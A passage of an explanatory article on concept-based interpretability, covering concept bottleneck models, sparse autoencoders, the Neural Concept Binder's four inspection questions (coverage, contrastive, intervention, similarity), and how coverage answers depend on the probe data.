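# Questions People Can Ask to Inspect the Concepts a Model Has Learned

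## Concept-based models and the four questions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A unit's activation measures how strongly it responds to an input. In most networks, the activations in the middle layers mean little to people. People who design concept-based models try to make these middle units stand for ideas that people can name, such as "purple" or "hooked beak", and build the network so that its outputs depend on them. A person can then inspect a unit by asking which examples it covers, why it applies instead of another, what changes when someone alters it, and which other units resemble it.

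Researchers became interested in these models out of dissatisfaction with explanations that highlight the most influential parts of an input. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car that a classifier marks as "positive". A heat map over the pixels shows that the car mattered, but not whether the classifier was reacting to a car, to something red or to something sporty. Nobody can therefore tell from the map how the classifier would treat a red bus.

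### What a concept is

The field has no single definition of a concept. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), the source of the four questions, defines a concept as "the label of a set of things that have something in ...". The things can be whole images (pictures of a park), objects (trees) or single properties of objects (the colour of a bird). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) puts nearly the same idea in mathematical form. It defines a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (the concept is absent) to 1 (it is present).

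Both definitions start from the set of things a concept covers. People usually also have in mind a rule for what belongs in that set. For example, a beak is hooked if its upper half curves down over the lower. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) combines the set and the rule by defining a concept as a pair (T, M), where T is a set of descriptions and M is a set of objects. M must contain exactly the objects that fit every description in T, and T must contain exactly the descriptions that are true of every object in M.

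This means that if every black object in a collection is round and every round object is black, "black" can't form a concept without "round", because the two descriptions cover the same objects. A model that learns from such a collection has the same problem, since no example shows whether its teacher meant "black" or "round".

### How a model can hold a concept

The most direct way is to give each concept its own unit and train that unit on labelled examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their model, one part, g, predicts a list of concept values from the input x, c = g(x), and a label predictor, f, makes the prediction from those values, y = f(c). The whole model is f(g(x)). It is called a "bottleneck" because the input can influence the prediction only through the concept values.

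A toy version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that g looks at a photograph and returns 0.9 for "hooked beak", 0.8 for "green feathers" and 0.2 for "webbed feet", and that f gives each species a weighted sum:

- parrot = 3 × hooked beak + 1 × green feathers − 2 × webbed feet = 2.7 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 3.1
- duck = −2 × hooked beak + 1 × green feathers + 3 × webbed feet = −1.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.4

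The model predicts a parrot. Koh and colleagues' real bird model worked the same way on a larger scale, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, 200 species and 11,788 photographs. When they trained both parts together, the model misclassified the species in 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got individual attributes wrong about 3% of the time. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

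The bird labels also show how easily a unit can match a concept's set without following its rule. Because the original labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow "black wings". In the training data, that label therefore covers every photograph of certain species, whatever colour the wings in it are. A unit that ignored wings and recognised those species would fit the label just as well.

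Some later designs represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. These numbers can carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage.

All of this requires people to label concepts in advance. A model can also find groups itself by clustering internal representations that lie close together, and a person can then look at each cluster and name it. A cluster is commonly stored as a prototype or an exemplar. A prototype is an average or typical representation of the cluster's members and need not correspond to any real image, while an exemplar is an actual member. Usage varies, however. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "prototype" for real training images and parts of them, such as the pattern of a hooked beak.

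Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that wasn't designed to represent them. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal space that researchers take to represent a concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes how to find one. For "stripes", a researcher feeds the network images with and without stripes, records the activations of one layer, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The researcher can then shift the activations of a zebra picture slightly along the vector to see whether "zebra" becomes more probable.

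A sparse autoencoder does not need the labelled images. It is a second network, trained to represent the first network's activations with a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature is one concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the encoder as a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is here the original activation vector, a is the long and mostly zero list of features, and σ is a function that keeps weak responses at zero. A decoder then reconstructs x as W_dec a + b_dec. For Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, they used autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer.

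The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so an explanation based on these features is, strictly speaking, about a slightly different model. Kůr and colleagues proved that the typical gap between the original outputs and the outputs from rebuilt activations is at most the reconstruction error times a constant. The constant measures how sharply the network's output can change when the activations change slightly.

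### The four questions

The list of four comes from *Neural Concept Binder*, which introduced a model that learns visual concepts from unlabelled images. Its designers wanted people to be able to check and correct what the model had learned, and they set out four kinds of inspection, which they called implicit, comparative, interventional and similarity-based. Plainer names are coverage, contrastive, intervention and similarity questions. Applied to the toy bird model, they might go like this:

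| Question | In plain words | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What are examples of this concept? | Six photographs in which "hooked beak" is strongly active |
| Contrastive | Why this concept and not that one? | Photographs under "hooked beak" next to photographs under "straight beak", so that the person can look for the difference |
| Intervention | What if this concept were different? | With "hooked beak" overwritten from 0.9 to 0, parrot drops to 0.4, duck rises to 1.4, and the prediction becomes duck |
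| Similarity | Which concepts are like this one? | "Pointed beak" is the nearest concept to "hooked beak"; "webbed feet" is far away |

### Older lists of questions

People drew up questions for AI systems long before anyone inspected concepts in neural networks. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, helped physicians choose antibiotics by applying rules that experts had written. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and laypeople would accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

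Answering "why" and "why not" is fairly easy when a system uses written rules. The University of Texas's *Explanation* describes the method for EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN. To explain why it reached a conclusion, the system reports the rules for that conclusion whose conditions held (in practice, with a certainty above 0.2). To answer "why not", it reports the first condition that failed. But according to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN stored no justification for the rules themselves, so it could not explain to a physician why a rule was sound.

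Later lists started from users' questions. Lim and Dey collected crowd workers' questions about software that reacts to its surroundings and sorted them into types, including why, why not, how, what if and what else. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists six similar types: how, why, why not, what if, how to (what would have to change for a different output) and what else (which similar inputs get a similar output).

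The best-known list is the XAI Question Bank, where XAI stands for explainable AI. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) describe it in *Questioning the AI*. They first identified which user question each existing explanation algorithm could answer and compared the results with Lim and Dey's types. They found two questions that the older list lacked, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". They then showed the draft to 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products, and asked what the users of those products wanted to know.

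The bank has nine categories, which Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, define in a line each. Data, output and performance ask for facts about the system: what it learned from, what people can expect from its output or do with it, and how well it works. "How" asks about its overall logic. The remaining five concern a particular prediction:

- Why: what is the reason for this prediction?
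- Why not: why did the system not give the prediction that the user expected?
- What if: how does the prediction change if the input changes?
- How to be that: what would have to change to get a different prediction?
- How to still be this: what could change without altering the prediction?

The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the draft categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question. "Why" and "why not" often ranked at the top and came up for every product. "What if" and the two "how to" questions ranked low and accounted for only three user questions in total. This is weak evidence that people don't want such explanations, since few commercial products offered them at the time and several practitioners saw uses for them once the interviewer brought them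 up.

A larger weakness is that designers spoke on behalf of users. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they searched museum collections with an AI tool. The researchers found the bank useful but had to add 11 questions, including who was responsible for the system and whether it learned from the user's own actions. They also struggled to tell some of the existing questions apart, because the same remark from an art historian could count as "How does the system make predictions?" or "What is the system's overall logic?"

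### Asking about a decision and asking about a concept

Almost everything on these lists is about a decision or about the system as a whole. If someone asks the toy model why it predicted a parrot, the answer is that "hooked beak" scored 0.9 and has a weight of 3. This fully explains the decision, but it doesn't explain what the unit labelled "hooked beak" responds to, or whether it has anything to do with beaks. Users do ask what concepts mean. Liao and colleagues found requests of the form "what do you mean by..." among the questions that the draft bank had missed.

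A "what if" question can be about a decision or about a concept. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who tells the model that an x-ray shows a bone spur and wants to know whether the arthritis grade would change. This question is about a decision, and the answer is a new grade. *Neural Concept Binder* lets a person ask what an object would be like if it had another concept, and the answer is a redrawn picture that shows what the concept means. Coverage questions resemble the "what else" questions on the older lists, except that they are about which inputs share a concept rather than a prediction. Questions about similarity between concepts have no counterpart on those lists, and they only make sense once a model has concepts to compare.

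### What an answer might tell

An answer to any of the four questions might show a person what the concept responds to, what the model does with it, or whether it matches the person's own idea, but a single answer doesn't necessarily show all three. Suppose the "hooked beak" unit is active for every hooked beak in the collection. The label predictor may still give it a weight of zero, in which case the unit doesn't affect any prediction. Or the weight may be large, but the unit may be responding to the branches parrots sit on rather than to their beaks.

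Measurements on language models show that what a feature responds to can differ from what it does to the model's output. Arad and colleagues gave sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the 20 words that a feature's direction most favours as output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on that list. The output score measures how far the model shifts towards the list when someone turns the feature up. A feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a moderate setting it produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

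Among 100 randomly chosen features per layer, few had high values on both scores. Early layers held mostly features of the "primary" kind and late layers mostly features of the "hair" kind. An input score of zero means that the words which activate a feature are not the words it promotes, though the feature may still respond strongly to some words. Someone who names a feature after its top examples can therefore be wrong to expect the model to act on that name. *ConceptViz* (2025), an interface for exploring such features, lets users test what activates a feature separately from how it affects the output. They can type a text and see how strongly the feature responds, then turn the feature up or down and compare the outputs.

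Concept vectors carry the same risk. Lee and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on a network's activations may detect a concept the network never uses, because a correlation is enough for detection. *Use and usability* (2026), a philosophy paper, takes a stricter view and suggests that information in one part of a system may not count as a representation at all if no other part can draw on it. In 2023 work on language models, the philosopher Harding proposed three tests for whether activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it.

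The criteria of information and use correspond closely to what a concept responds to and what the model does with it, and later writers have kept versions of both. Misrepresentation is more contested. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it off the list of criteria. For concept-based models, it is hard to do without some version of misrepresentation, because a unit can only be wrong about hooked beaks if something makes it a unit for hooked beaks. The training labels establish this in a bottleneck model, but for a cluster or a sparse feature, often the only candidate is the name somebody gave it afterwards.

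Whether the concept matches the person's idea depends partly on the person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", but Marconato and colleagues point out that it is gibberish to most patients. Labels from an existing dataset may also have familiar names but different meanings from the ones the user has in mind. Barbiero and colleagues consider a translation between the model's vocabulary and a person's sound if the translated word is true of the same objects, so "black" may become "noir" but not "un".

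The usual measurement of this kind is concept accuracy, the rate at which a model's concept values agree with human labels on examples held back from training. Koh and colleagues rely on it, with the caveat that a unit that has learned a coincidence can still score well if the held-back examples contain the same coincidence. Marconato and colleagues add that concept accuracy is not enough to detect leakage. A high score is good evidence that the model and the labellers agree on the examples collected, but much weaker evidence that they follow the same rule.

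## One model that answers all four questions

The model behind the four questions grew out of the interactive Concept Swapping Network, an earlier model from the same research group in Darmstadt. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021) built that network in *Interactive Disentanglement* so that a person could look at its concepts and correct them.

### The forerunner

The Concept Swapping Network works on small pictures of a single flat shape: a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, large or small, in some shade of red, green, blue or yellow. For each of the three attributes (colour, shape and size), the network has six prototype slots. Each slot is a list of numbers that starts random and gets its meaning from training. To describe a picture's colour, the network computes a colour encoding, compares it with the six colour slots and turns the six similarities into shares that add up to 1. During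 training, Stammer and colleagues sharpened the shares in steps until one slot had almost all the weight. A decoder, the part of the network that draws, then rebuilds the picture using only the 18 shares from the three attributes.

The network learns to keep colour in the colour slots by swapping their contents between pictures. The training pictures come in pairs, labelled with the one or two attributes they share. For example, given a dark blue circle and a light blue triangle, the network swaps the contents of their colour slots and then rebuilds both pictures. If the colour slots held anything about roundness, the triangle would come out wrong, so the training error, which compares pixels, pushes the slots towards what the two pictures have in common. Because the shades differ, the slots end up representing a typical blue.

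To show a person what a slot has come to mean, the network can group new pictures that fall on the same slot, and the person checks whether they belong together. Alternatively, the decoder can draw the slot's typical instance, such as an object in the typical blue.

In two training runs, the network had assigned pentagons and circles to the same slot. A person who saw the group would notice the mixture at once. To simulate the correction such a person might make, Stammer and colleagues added a penalty that tied every pentagon in the training set to an unused slot, and trained the network further.

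A standard numerical check would not have revealed this fault. Before any correction, a simple classifier (a decision tree) could identify the 32 combinations of colour, shape and size from the slot shares with 99.92% accuracy. That figure is an average over five runs that barely differed, so accuracy must have been nearly as high in the two faulty runs. The classifier presumably distinguished pentagons from circles by small leftover amounts in other slots, which a person looking at the winning slot would not see.

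### How the Neural Concept Binder forms its concepts

The 2021 network needs someone to say what each pair of pictures has in common. The Neural Concept Binder instead learns from single, unlabelled images, which can contain several objects. *Neural Concept Binder* describes two stages. The first produces continuous encodings, which are lists of numbers that can take any value, and the second turns them into a short list of concept numbers.

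The first stage is an existing model called SysBinder, which begins by sorting the image into objects. It has several slots (here a slot is a place for one object, not a prototype), which compete for each part of the image. If one slot takes most of the pixels of a red cube, less of the cube is left for the others. After several rounds, each slot usually holds one object.

SysBinder also divides every slot into blocks, 8 for simple scenes and 16 for more varied ones. Each block must represent its content as a mixture of vectors from its own learned list. This encourages blocks to specialise in different attributes, so one may hold shape and another colour. A decoder redraws the image from all the blocks, and the whole system is trained to make the redrawn image match the original. Training doesn't specify which block should hold colour, and several may end up holding colour information.

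In the second stage, after this training, the designers ran the encoder on images of single objects and collected the results for each block separately. They then applied HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds regions where points lie close together and doesn't require the number of groups in advance. Each cluster becomes a concept, named by a letter for its block and a number for the cluster, such as H5.

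For every concept, the model stores the encodings of one prototype, here the cluster's average, and of some exemplars. These entries form what the designers call the retrieval corpus. To classify a new object, the binder compares each of its blocks with the stored entries for that block and takes the concept number of the nearest one:

l* = argmin_l d(enc_l, z), and c = v_l*

Here z is the object's encoding in that block, enc_l is the l-th stored entry, v_l is that entry's concept number, and d is the straight-line distance. The result c is the object's concept in that block.

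Invented numbers for a colour block with only two dimensions show how this works. Suppose that the corpus has one entry for green at (1, 0) and one for purple at (0, 1), and that an object's colour block comes out at (0.6, 0.5):

- distance to green = √((1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)²) = √0.41 ≈ 0.64
- distance to purple = √((0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.5)²) = √0.61 ≈ 0.78

Green is nearer, so the object counts as green. An object at (0.95, 0.05) is a much clearer case but would get the same concept number, because the number doesn't record how close the decision was. The result also depends on which exemplars are stored. If the corpus also had a purple exemplar at (0.5, 0.8), which is only 0.32 away from the first object, that object would count as purple.

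### How it answers each question

For a coverage question about H5, the binder returns H5's stored exemplars or searches other images for objects it assigns to H5. The designers printed such examples for two blocks of one model. Block 2 had three clear shape concepts and a fourth whose examples had no obvious common property. The concepts in block 8 were colours, but one was ambiguous and two others both looked purple.

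For a contrastive question ("Why does this object have concept H5 and not H1?"), the binder shows examples of both concepts, and the person has to compare them. This answer includes no information about the particular object, even though the distances that determined its concept are available and could be split into parts.

For an intervention question, the binder overwrites the object's block with a stored encoding of the other concept (H1 instead of H5), leaves the other blocks unchanged, and the decoder redraws the image. When the designers put encodings of other concepts into block 2, the object changed shape. As a control, they also replaced the block with an exemplar of the concept it already had. The shape stayed the same, so swapping alone did not cause the change.

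The model answers a similarity question with the distance between the two concepts' encodings. In the toy example, green and purple are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A distance is only as meaningful as the space it is measured in, but the designers use these distances mainly to look for faults in that space. If two concepts are close together but look nothing alike to a person, the encoder has probably mixed up attributes, and rearranging the clusters won't fix that.

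Coverage and contrastive answers therefore come from the discrete corpus, and similarity answers come from the continuous space. *Neural Concept Binder* groups intervention with coverage and contrastive questions, since the replacement is an entry in the corpus. But the decoder draws the picture from the continuous numbers in that entry, so the result depends on both the corpus and the continuous space.

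### What a redrawn picture can leave out

A redrawn picture is easy to understand, but it shows only how the decoder responds to a block, not how the whole system uses the concept. In the binder's experiments, classifiers receive the concept numbers instead, and they can respond quite differently.

For example, swapping one of the two purple concepts for the other might produce the same purple object, but a classifier treats them as unrelated symbols and may have learned a rule that uses only one of them. Conversely, two exemplars of one concept may produce visibly different drawings, even though the classifier receives the same number for both. Finding out whether a classifier's prediction would change requires changing the concept and running the classifier.

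The drawings themselves can also be wrong. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) swapped blocks between objects and redrew the scenes with several models, including SysBinder, the binder's first stage. On two of their three sets of synthetic scenes, the swaps changed the intended attribute and looked right. On the third, even the best SysBinder run had trouble changing an object's size.

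One way to tie the picture more closely to the computation is to make the model use the picture. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, do this for concepts that people have labelled. Their model matches parts of an image to learned prototypes and reads off the concepts that belong to each prototype. Before using a prototype e, the model draws it as an image and encodes that image again:

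e′ = f_enc(f_image(e))

It then uses only e′, so the prototype cannot contain information that is missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the designers also replace each prototype with the closest real image part, which keeps the pictures realistic. The guarantee is limited, because the encoder may still react to a detail in the picture that a person overlooks.

On bird photographs, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, getting 90.0% of concepts right compared with 89.9%. It was less accurate on photographs of celebrities' faces, with 78.5% compared with 81.3%.

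### How much the concepts retain

The binder reduces an object from 2,048 continuous numbers to at most 16 concept numbers, which could easily lose important information. To measure this loss, the designers trained decision trees to predict attributes such as colour and shape from each encoding. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in colour, size and material, and CLEVR-Easy, in which only colour and shape vary.

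With 2,000 training examples, the trees reached 97.3% on CLEVR from the binder's concepts and 98.9% from the continuous encodings. With only 20 examples, the concepts did better, at 88.6% against 79.1%. The gap at 20 examples was larger on CLEVR-Easy, at 94.2% against 64.9%. So the concepts keep nearly all the information about these attributes, in a form that lets a simple classifier learn from very few examples.

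The result doesn't show that each concept corresponds to one attribute value, because a decision tree can combine blocks and would do well even if no single concept stood for "purple". The number of concepts also makes them hard to check by eye. Most blocks had up to 20 concepts on CLEVR-Easy and up to 50 on CLEVR, but some had many more. Some of those blocks encoded an object's position, which varies continuously and has no natural clusters.

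### Visual Sudoku, and corrections to the concepts

A harder test used Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits, so every 1 in a puzzle might be a yellow sphere. The solver gets up to ten example pictures for each digit and learns which concepts go with which digit. It then translates the grid's 51 pictures into digits, and misreading a single picture can make the puzzle unsolvable. The last step is to solve an ordinary Sudoku.

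The designers also used the puzzles to test corrections. Because the corpus is an explicit list, a person can edit it without retraining the encoder:

- To merge two concepts, such as the two purples, the person gives all their entries the same concept number.
- To delete a concept, the person removes its entries, and objects that used to match them go to the nearest remaining concept. Deleting one misplaced exemplar works the same way.
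- To add a concept, the person stores encodings of some examples under a new number.

They tried the first two kinds of edit with advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4 described the exemplars of each concept. A program then deleted a concept if its exemplars had no property in common, and merged two concepts if all their exemplars shared a property. They also tried deletions alone, with advice from a "simulated human". The table gives the share of puzzles solved with ten examples per digit, averaged over three training runs.

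| Source of the concepts | Puzzles with colour and shape | Puzzles with all four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| True attribute labels | 100% | 100% |
| Encoder trained on attribute labels | 44% | 78% |
| Binder, uncorrected | 63% | 38% |
| Binder, corrected on GPT-4's advice | 62% | 28% |
| Binder, corrected by the simulated human | 70% | 49% |
| The same, with one run left out | 70% | 73% |

*Neural Concept Binder* reports that, without corrections, the binder solved about 50% of puzzles on average, against about 61% for the encoder trained on labels. The binder did better than the encoder on the simpler puzzles but much worse on the others. The designers suggest that a misread colour does more damage in the simpler puzzles, where several digits often share a colour, and that the binder's extra concepts reduce the effect of such errors. SysBinder's own discrete codes, without the binder's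 clustering, solved none of the puzzles.

GPT-4's advice helped when examples were scarce. With one example per digit, it raised the share of simpler puzzles solved from 6% to 35%. With ten examples, the advice hurt performance, mostly on the puzzles with all four attributes. GPT-4 had described the objects inconsistently, and its advice removed or merged concepts that carried useful information.

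The simulated human did better, but it was not much like a person. It was another decision tree, trained on the true attribute labels to predict the objects' attributes from the binder's concepts, and the concepts that were unimportant to its predictions were deleted. It used no example pictures. The improvement shows that good deletions help, but not that a person could find them by asking the model for examples, which is what the inspection questions are for.

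Three runs are also very few for results this uneven. The published averages and spreads imply that the corrected runs solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles with all four attributes. The designers say that similarity inspection can identify models with a poor first stage, and the last row of the table leaves out one run for that reason. On these puzzles it was the run at 2%, and leaving it out raises the average from 49% to 73%. On the simpler puzzles, the same arithmetic gives runs at about 97%, 69% and 44%, and the run left out was the one at 69%, not the worst one. The inspection may still have found a real fault in that run's encodings.

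The designers also tested adding concepts, on a smaller scale. In one model, they took a block that encoded position and replaced its entries with examples of objects on the left and right of the scene. A classifier could then easily read "left" and "right" from the block. This suggests that people can add a distinction they need even where clustering hasn't produced it, as long as the encoder has kept the information.

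### Reading a classifier through its concepts

The designers also trained a neural network to sort images into three classes using the binder's concepts, then checked which concepts mattered for each class. For the class "large grey cube", the important concepts were C4, H5, K5, O13 and P6. A person who looked at examples of each found that three meant grey, one meant large, and H5 covered both red and grey objects. The resulting rule was "a large grey object", which omitted the cube shape.

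The network apparently left out shape because size and colour are enough to distinguish the first class from the other two, which were small metal cubes and large blue spheres. But the example also shows how much work the person has to do. Grey was spread over four blocks, and anyone who found only C4 would have missed most of it.

This matters when a concept is misleading. In another experiment, all the large cubes in one class's training images were grey, but in the test images they could be any colour. The classifier scored 99.22% on held-back images that kept this pattern and 79.29% on the test images, so it had evidently been relying on grey. The designers tried retraining the classifier with a penalty for using the grey concepts, and they also tried setting those concepts to zero and retraining it on the rest. The second method was simpler and worked better. They showed this on a single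 model, and it required knowing which concepts stood for grey.

### Successors and photographs

All of these results come from computer-drawn scenes with a few plain objects, where attributes such as colour and shape vary neatly. Photographs are much less tidy, and the models that have been extended to them provide only some of the four answers.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), from the same group as the binder, uses existing detectors to cut objects out of photographs. A second pretrained model describes each cutout and the whole image with concepts from a general vocabulary, and a linear layer makes the prediction. On a new test that requires reasoning about several objects, such as recognising a pair of pets, adding object concepts to whole-image concepts raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8%. People can see which concepts apply to which object, at least before the model pools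 the concepts. The design has no decoder, so it can't draw an object with one concept changed. Small cutouts also tend to get unreliable descriptions.

*DiCo* (2026) uses slots divided into attributes to find a particular person in a collection of photographs from a written description. Images and text share the same slots, and each slot is divided into concepts such as colour, texture and shape.

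Gandhi and colleagues also used synthetic images but changed attributes in a different way. They took two objects that differed only in, say, colour and subtracted one object's encoding from the other's. Adding the difference to a third object's encoding changed that object's colour in the redrawn scene. For this to work generally, two separate estimates of the same change should point in nearly the same direction. On CLEVR-Easy, their similarity was 0.66 to 0.75, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.16 to 0.22 for changes to different attributes. On MOVi-C, a more realistic set of rendered scenes, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10, which Gandhi and colleagues blame on errors in separating the objects.

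*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest counterpart to the binder for photographs. Like the binder, it learns without labels and assigns things to the nearest stored prototype. It starts from a large pretrained vision network, which it leaves unchanged. It has 1,024 prototypes, picks at most 16 for an image, and assigns every small patch to one of those. The resulting concepts are mostly parts of things, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, and a second code records what kind of wheel or nose it is. A decoder then reconstructs the original network's summary of the image from these codes alone. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a linear classifier reached 83.2% accuracy from the reconstructed summary and 83.4% from the original.

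DisParQ answers "what if" differently from the binder. It removes a part concept, decodes the rest and measures how far the score for the predicted class falls. Its decoder produces features instead of pixels, so there is no picture to look at. But the classifier uses these features, so the answer is about the classifier.

Pardyl and colleagues also tested their concepts on 120 people, who saw examples of a concept and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% and 53% of the time for two earlier models, where guessing would give 25%. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) also ran a user study in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. People found the concepts that their model had found without labels easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. The binder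 has not been tested with people, so we don't know how well they would do with its four answers.

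## Which examples does a concept cover?

The coverage question is "What are examples of this concept?" A complete answer would list every input to which the concept applies, and nobody can write that list for all possible photographs or sentences. People instead get a sample or a summary of it, usually in one of five forms:

- Stored exemplars: the model keeps some actual members of the concept and shows them, as the Neural Concept Binder does.
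- The strongest examples: someone runs a collection of images or sentences through the model, sorts them by a unit's activation and looks at the top few.
- Examples from the whole range: the person also looks at inputs that activate the unit moderately or weakly.
- Synthetic images, also called feature visualisations: a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the image activates the unit very strongly.
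- A written description: a person or a language model looks at examples and writes down what they have in common.

Methods that match units to labelled concepts normally consider only a unit's strongest activations, the top 0.5%, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They argue that this gives a partial view, because a different cut-off can lead to a different explanation.

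### Precision and recall

One way to check an answer is to treat the concept as a classifier. If someone names a feature "purple", each activation counts as a prediction that the image contains something purple. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 images contain something purple, and that the feature is active on 200 images, including 90 of those 120.

- Precision is the share of the active images that are purple: 90 / 200 = 45%
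- Recall is the share of the purple images that activate the feature: 90 / 120 = 75%

So the feature misses 30 purple images and responds to 110 images with nothing purple in them. Yet the 20 images it responds to most strongly may all be purple. Someone who looks only at those sees a precision of 100% and can't tell that they are only a sixth of the purple images. Including images further down the ranking raises recall, because more of the purple images are counted, but lowers precision, because more images with nothing purple are counted too.

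Researchers often combine the two figures into one, called F1, which is high only if both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.45 × 0.75 / (0.45 + 0.75) ≈ 0.56. Plain accuracy would be misleading. The feature is correct on 860 of the 1,000 images, or 86%, but a feature that was never active would score 88%.

Precision also depends on how common purple images are in the collection. The feature responds to 110 of the 880 images without purple, or one in eight. In another collection of 1,000 images with only 40 purple ones, the same rates would give 30 correct activations and 120 false ones, and precision would fall to 20%.

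La Rosa and colleagues define similar measures for images in which people have outlined the objects. Sample coverage is close to recall: among images that contain a concept, it is the share where the unit's activation overlaps that concept. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's activated area that falls on the concept, which is close to precision. They calculate both measures separately for different ranges of activation.

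These measures require knowing which inputs really have the concept. For a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, nobody has a list of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tended to occur together, and some could be active only when a more general one was, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of autoencoder on these activations, matched each learned feature to the closest true one, and scored it as a classifier.

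The best kind of autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the most frequent features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features. Letting an autoencoder use more features at a time raised recall and lowered precision. The kind that reconstructed the activations best did poorly at recovering the true features, so a low reconstruction error isn't evidence that an autoencoder has recovered them.

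The test was easy in one respect, because every true feature was a straight direction, as autoencoders assume. But the autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, which made the test harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that size because real language models probably also have more features than any autoencoder trained on them.

### How the answer changes with the data

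A unit's strongest examples can share an obvious theme and still mislead, because the theme can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the same model, Google's language model BERT, on text from different sources and looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

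To find out how common this was, the researchers collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and mixed them with 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people examined each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

They also tested 33 random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Both people found a pattern in 82% of these. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network has a neuron dedicated to that theme, since random directions produce clear themes just as often.

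Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each of the four collections occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing. The people judging the sets probably contributed too, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

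Some neurons did have a more stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as activation increased, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but it suggests that most of the patterns a person would find in one collection don't carry over to the others.

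### Ramaswamy and colleagues' three tests

Explanations of image models depend on the data in the same way. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it twice, using two collections of images in which people had labelled the objects, first ADE20k (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103 images). Researchers call such a collection a probe dataset because they use it to find out what a trained model responds to.

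Three methods of explanation gave different results for the two collections:

- NetDissect names a unit after the labelled concept that overlaps most with its strongest activations. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names. Unit 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.
- The researchers computed concept vectors for the same 32 concepts from each collection. The two vectors for a concept had an average similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet the vectors were reasonably good at detecting their concepts.
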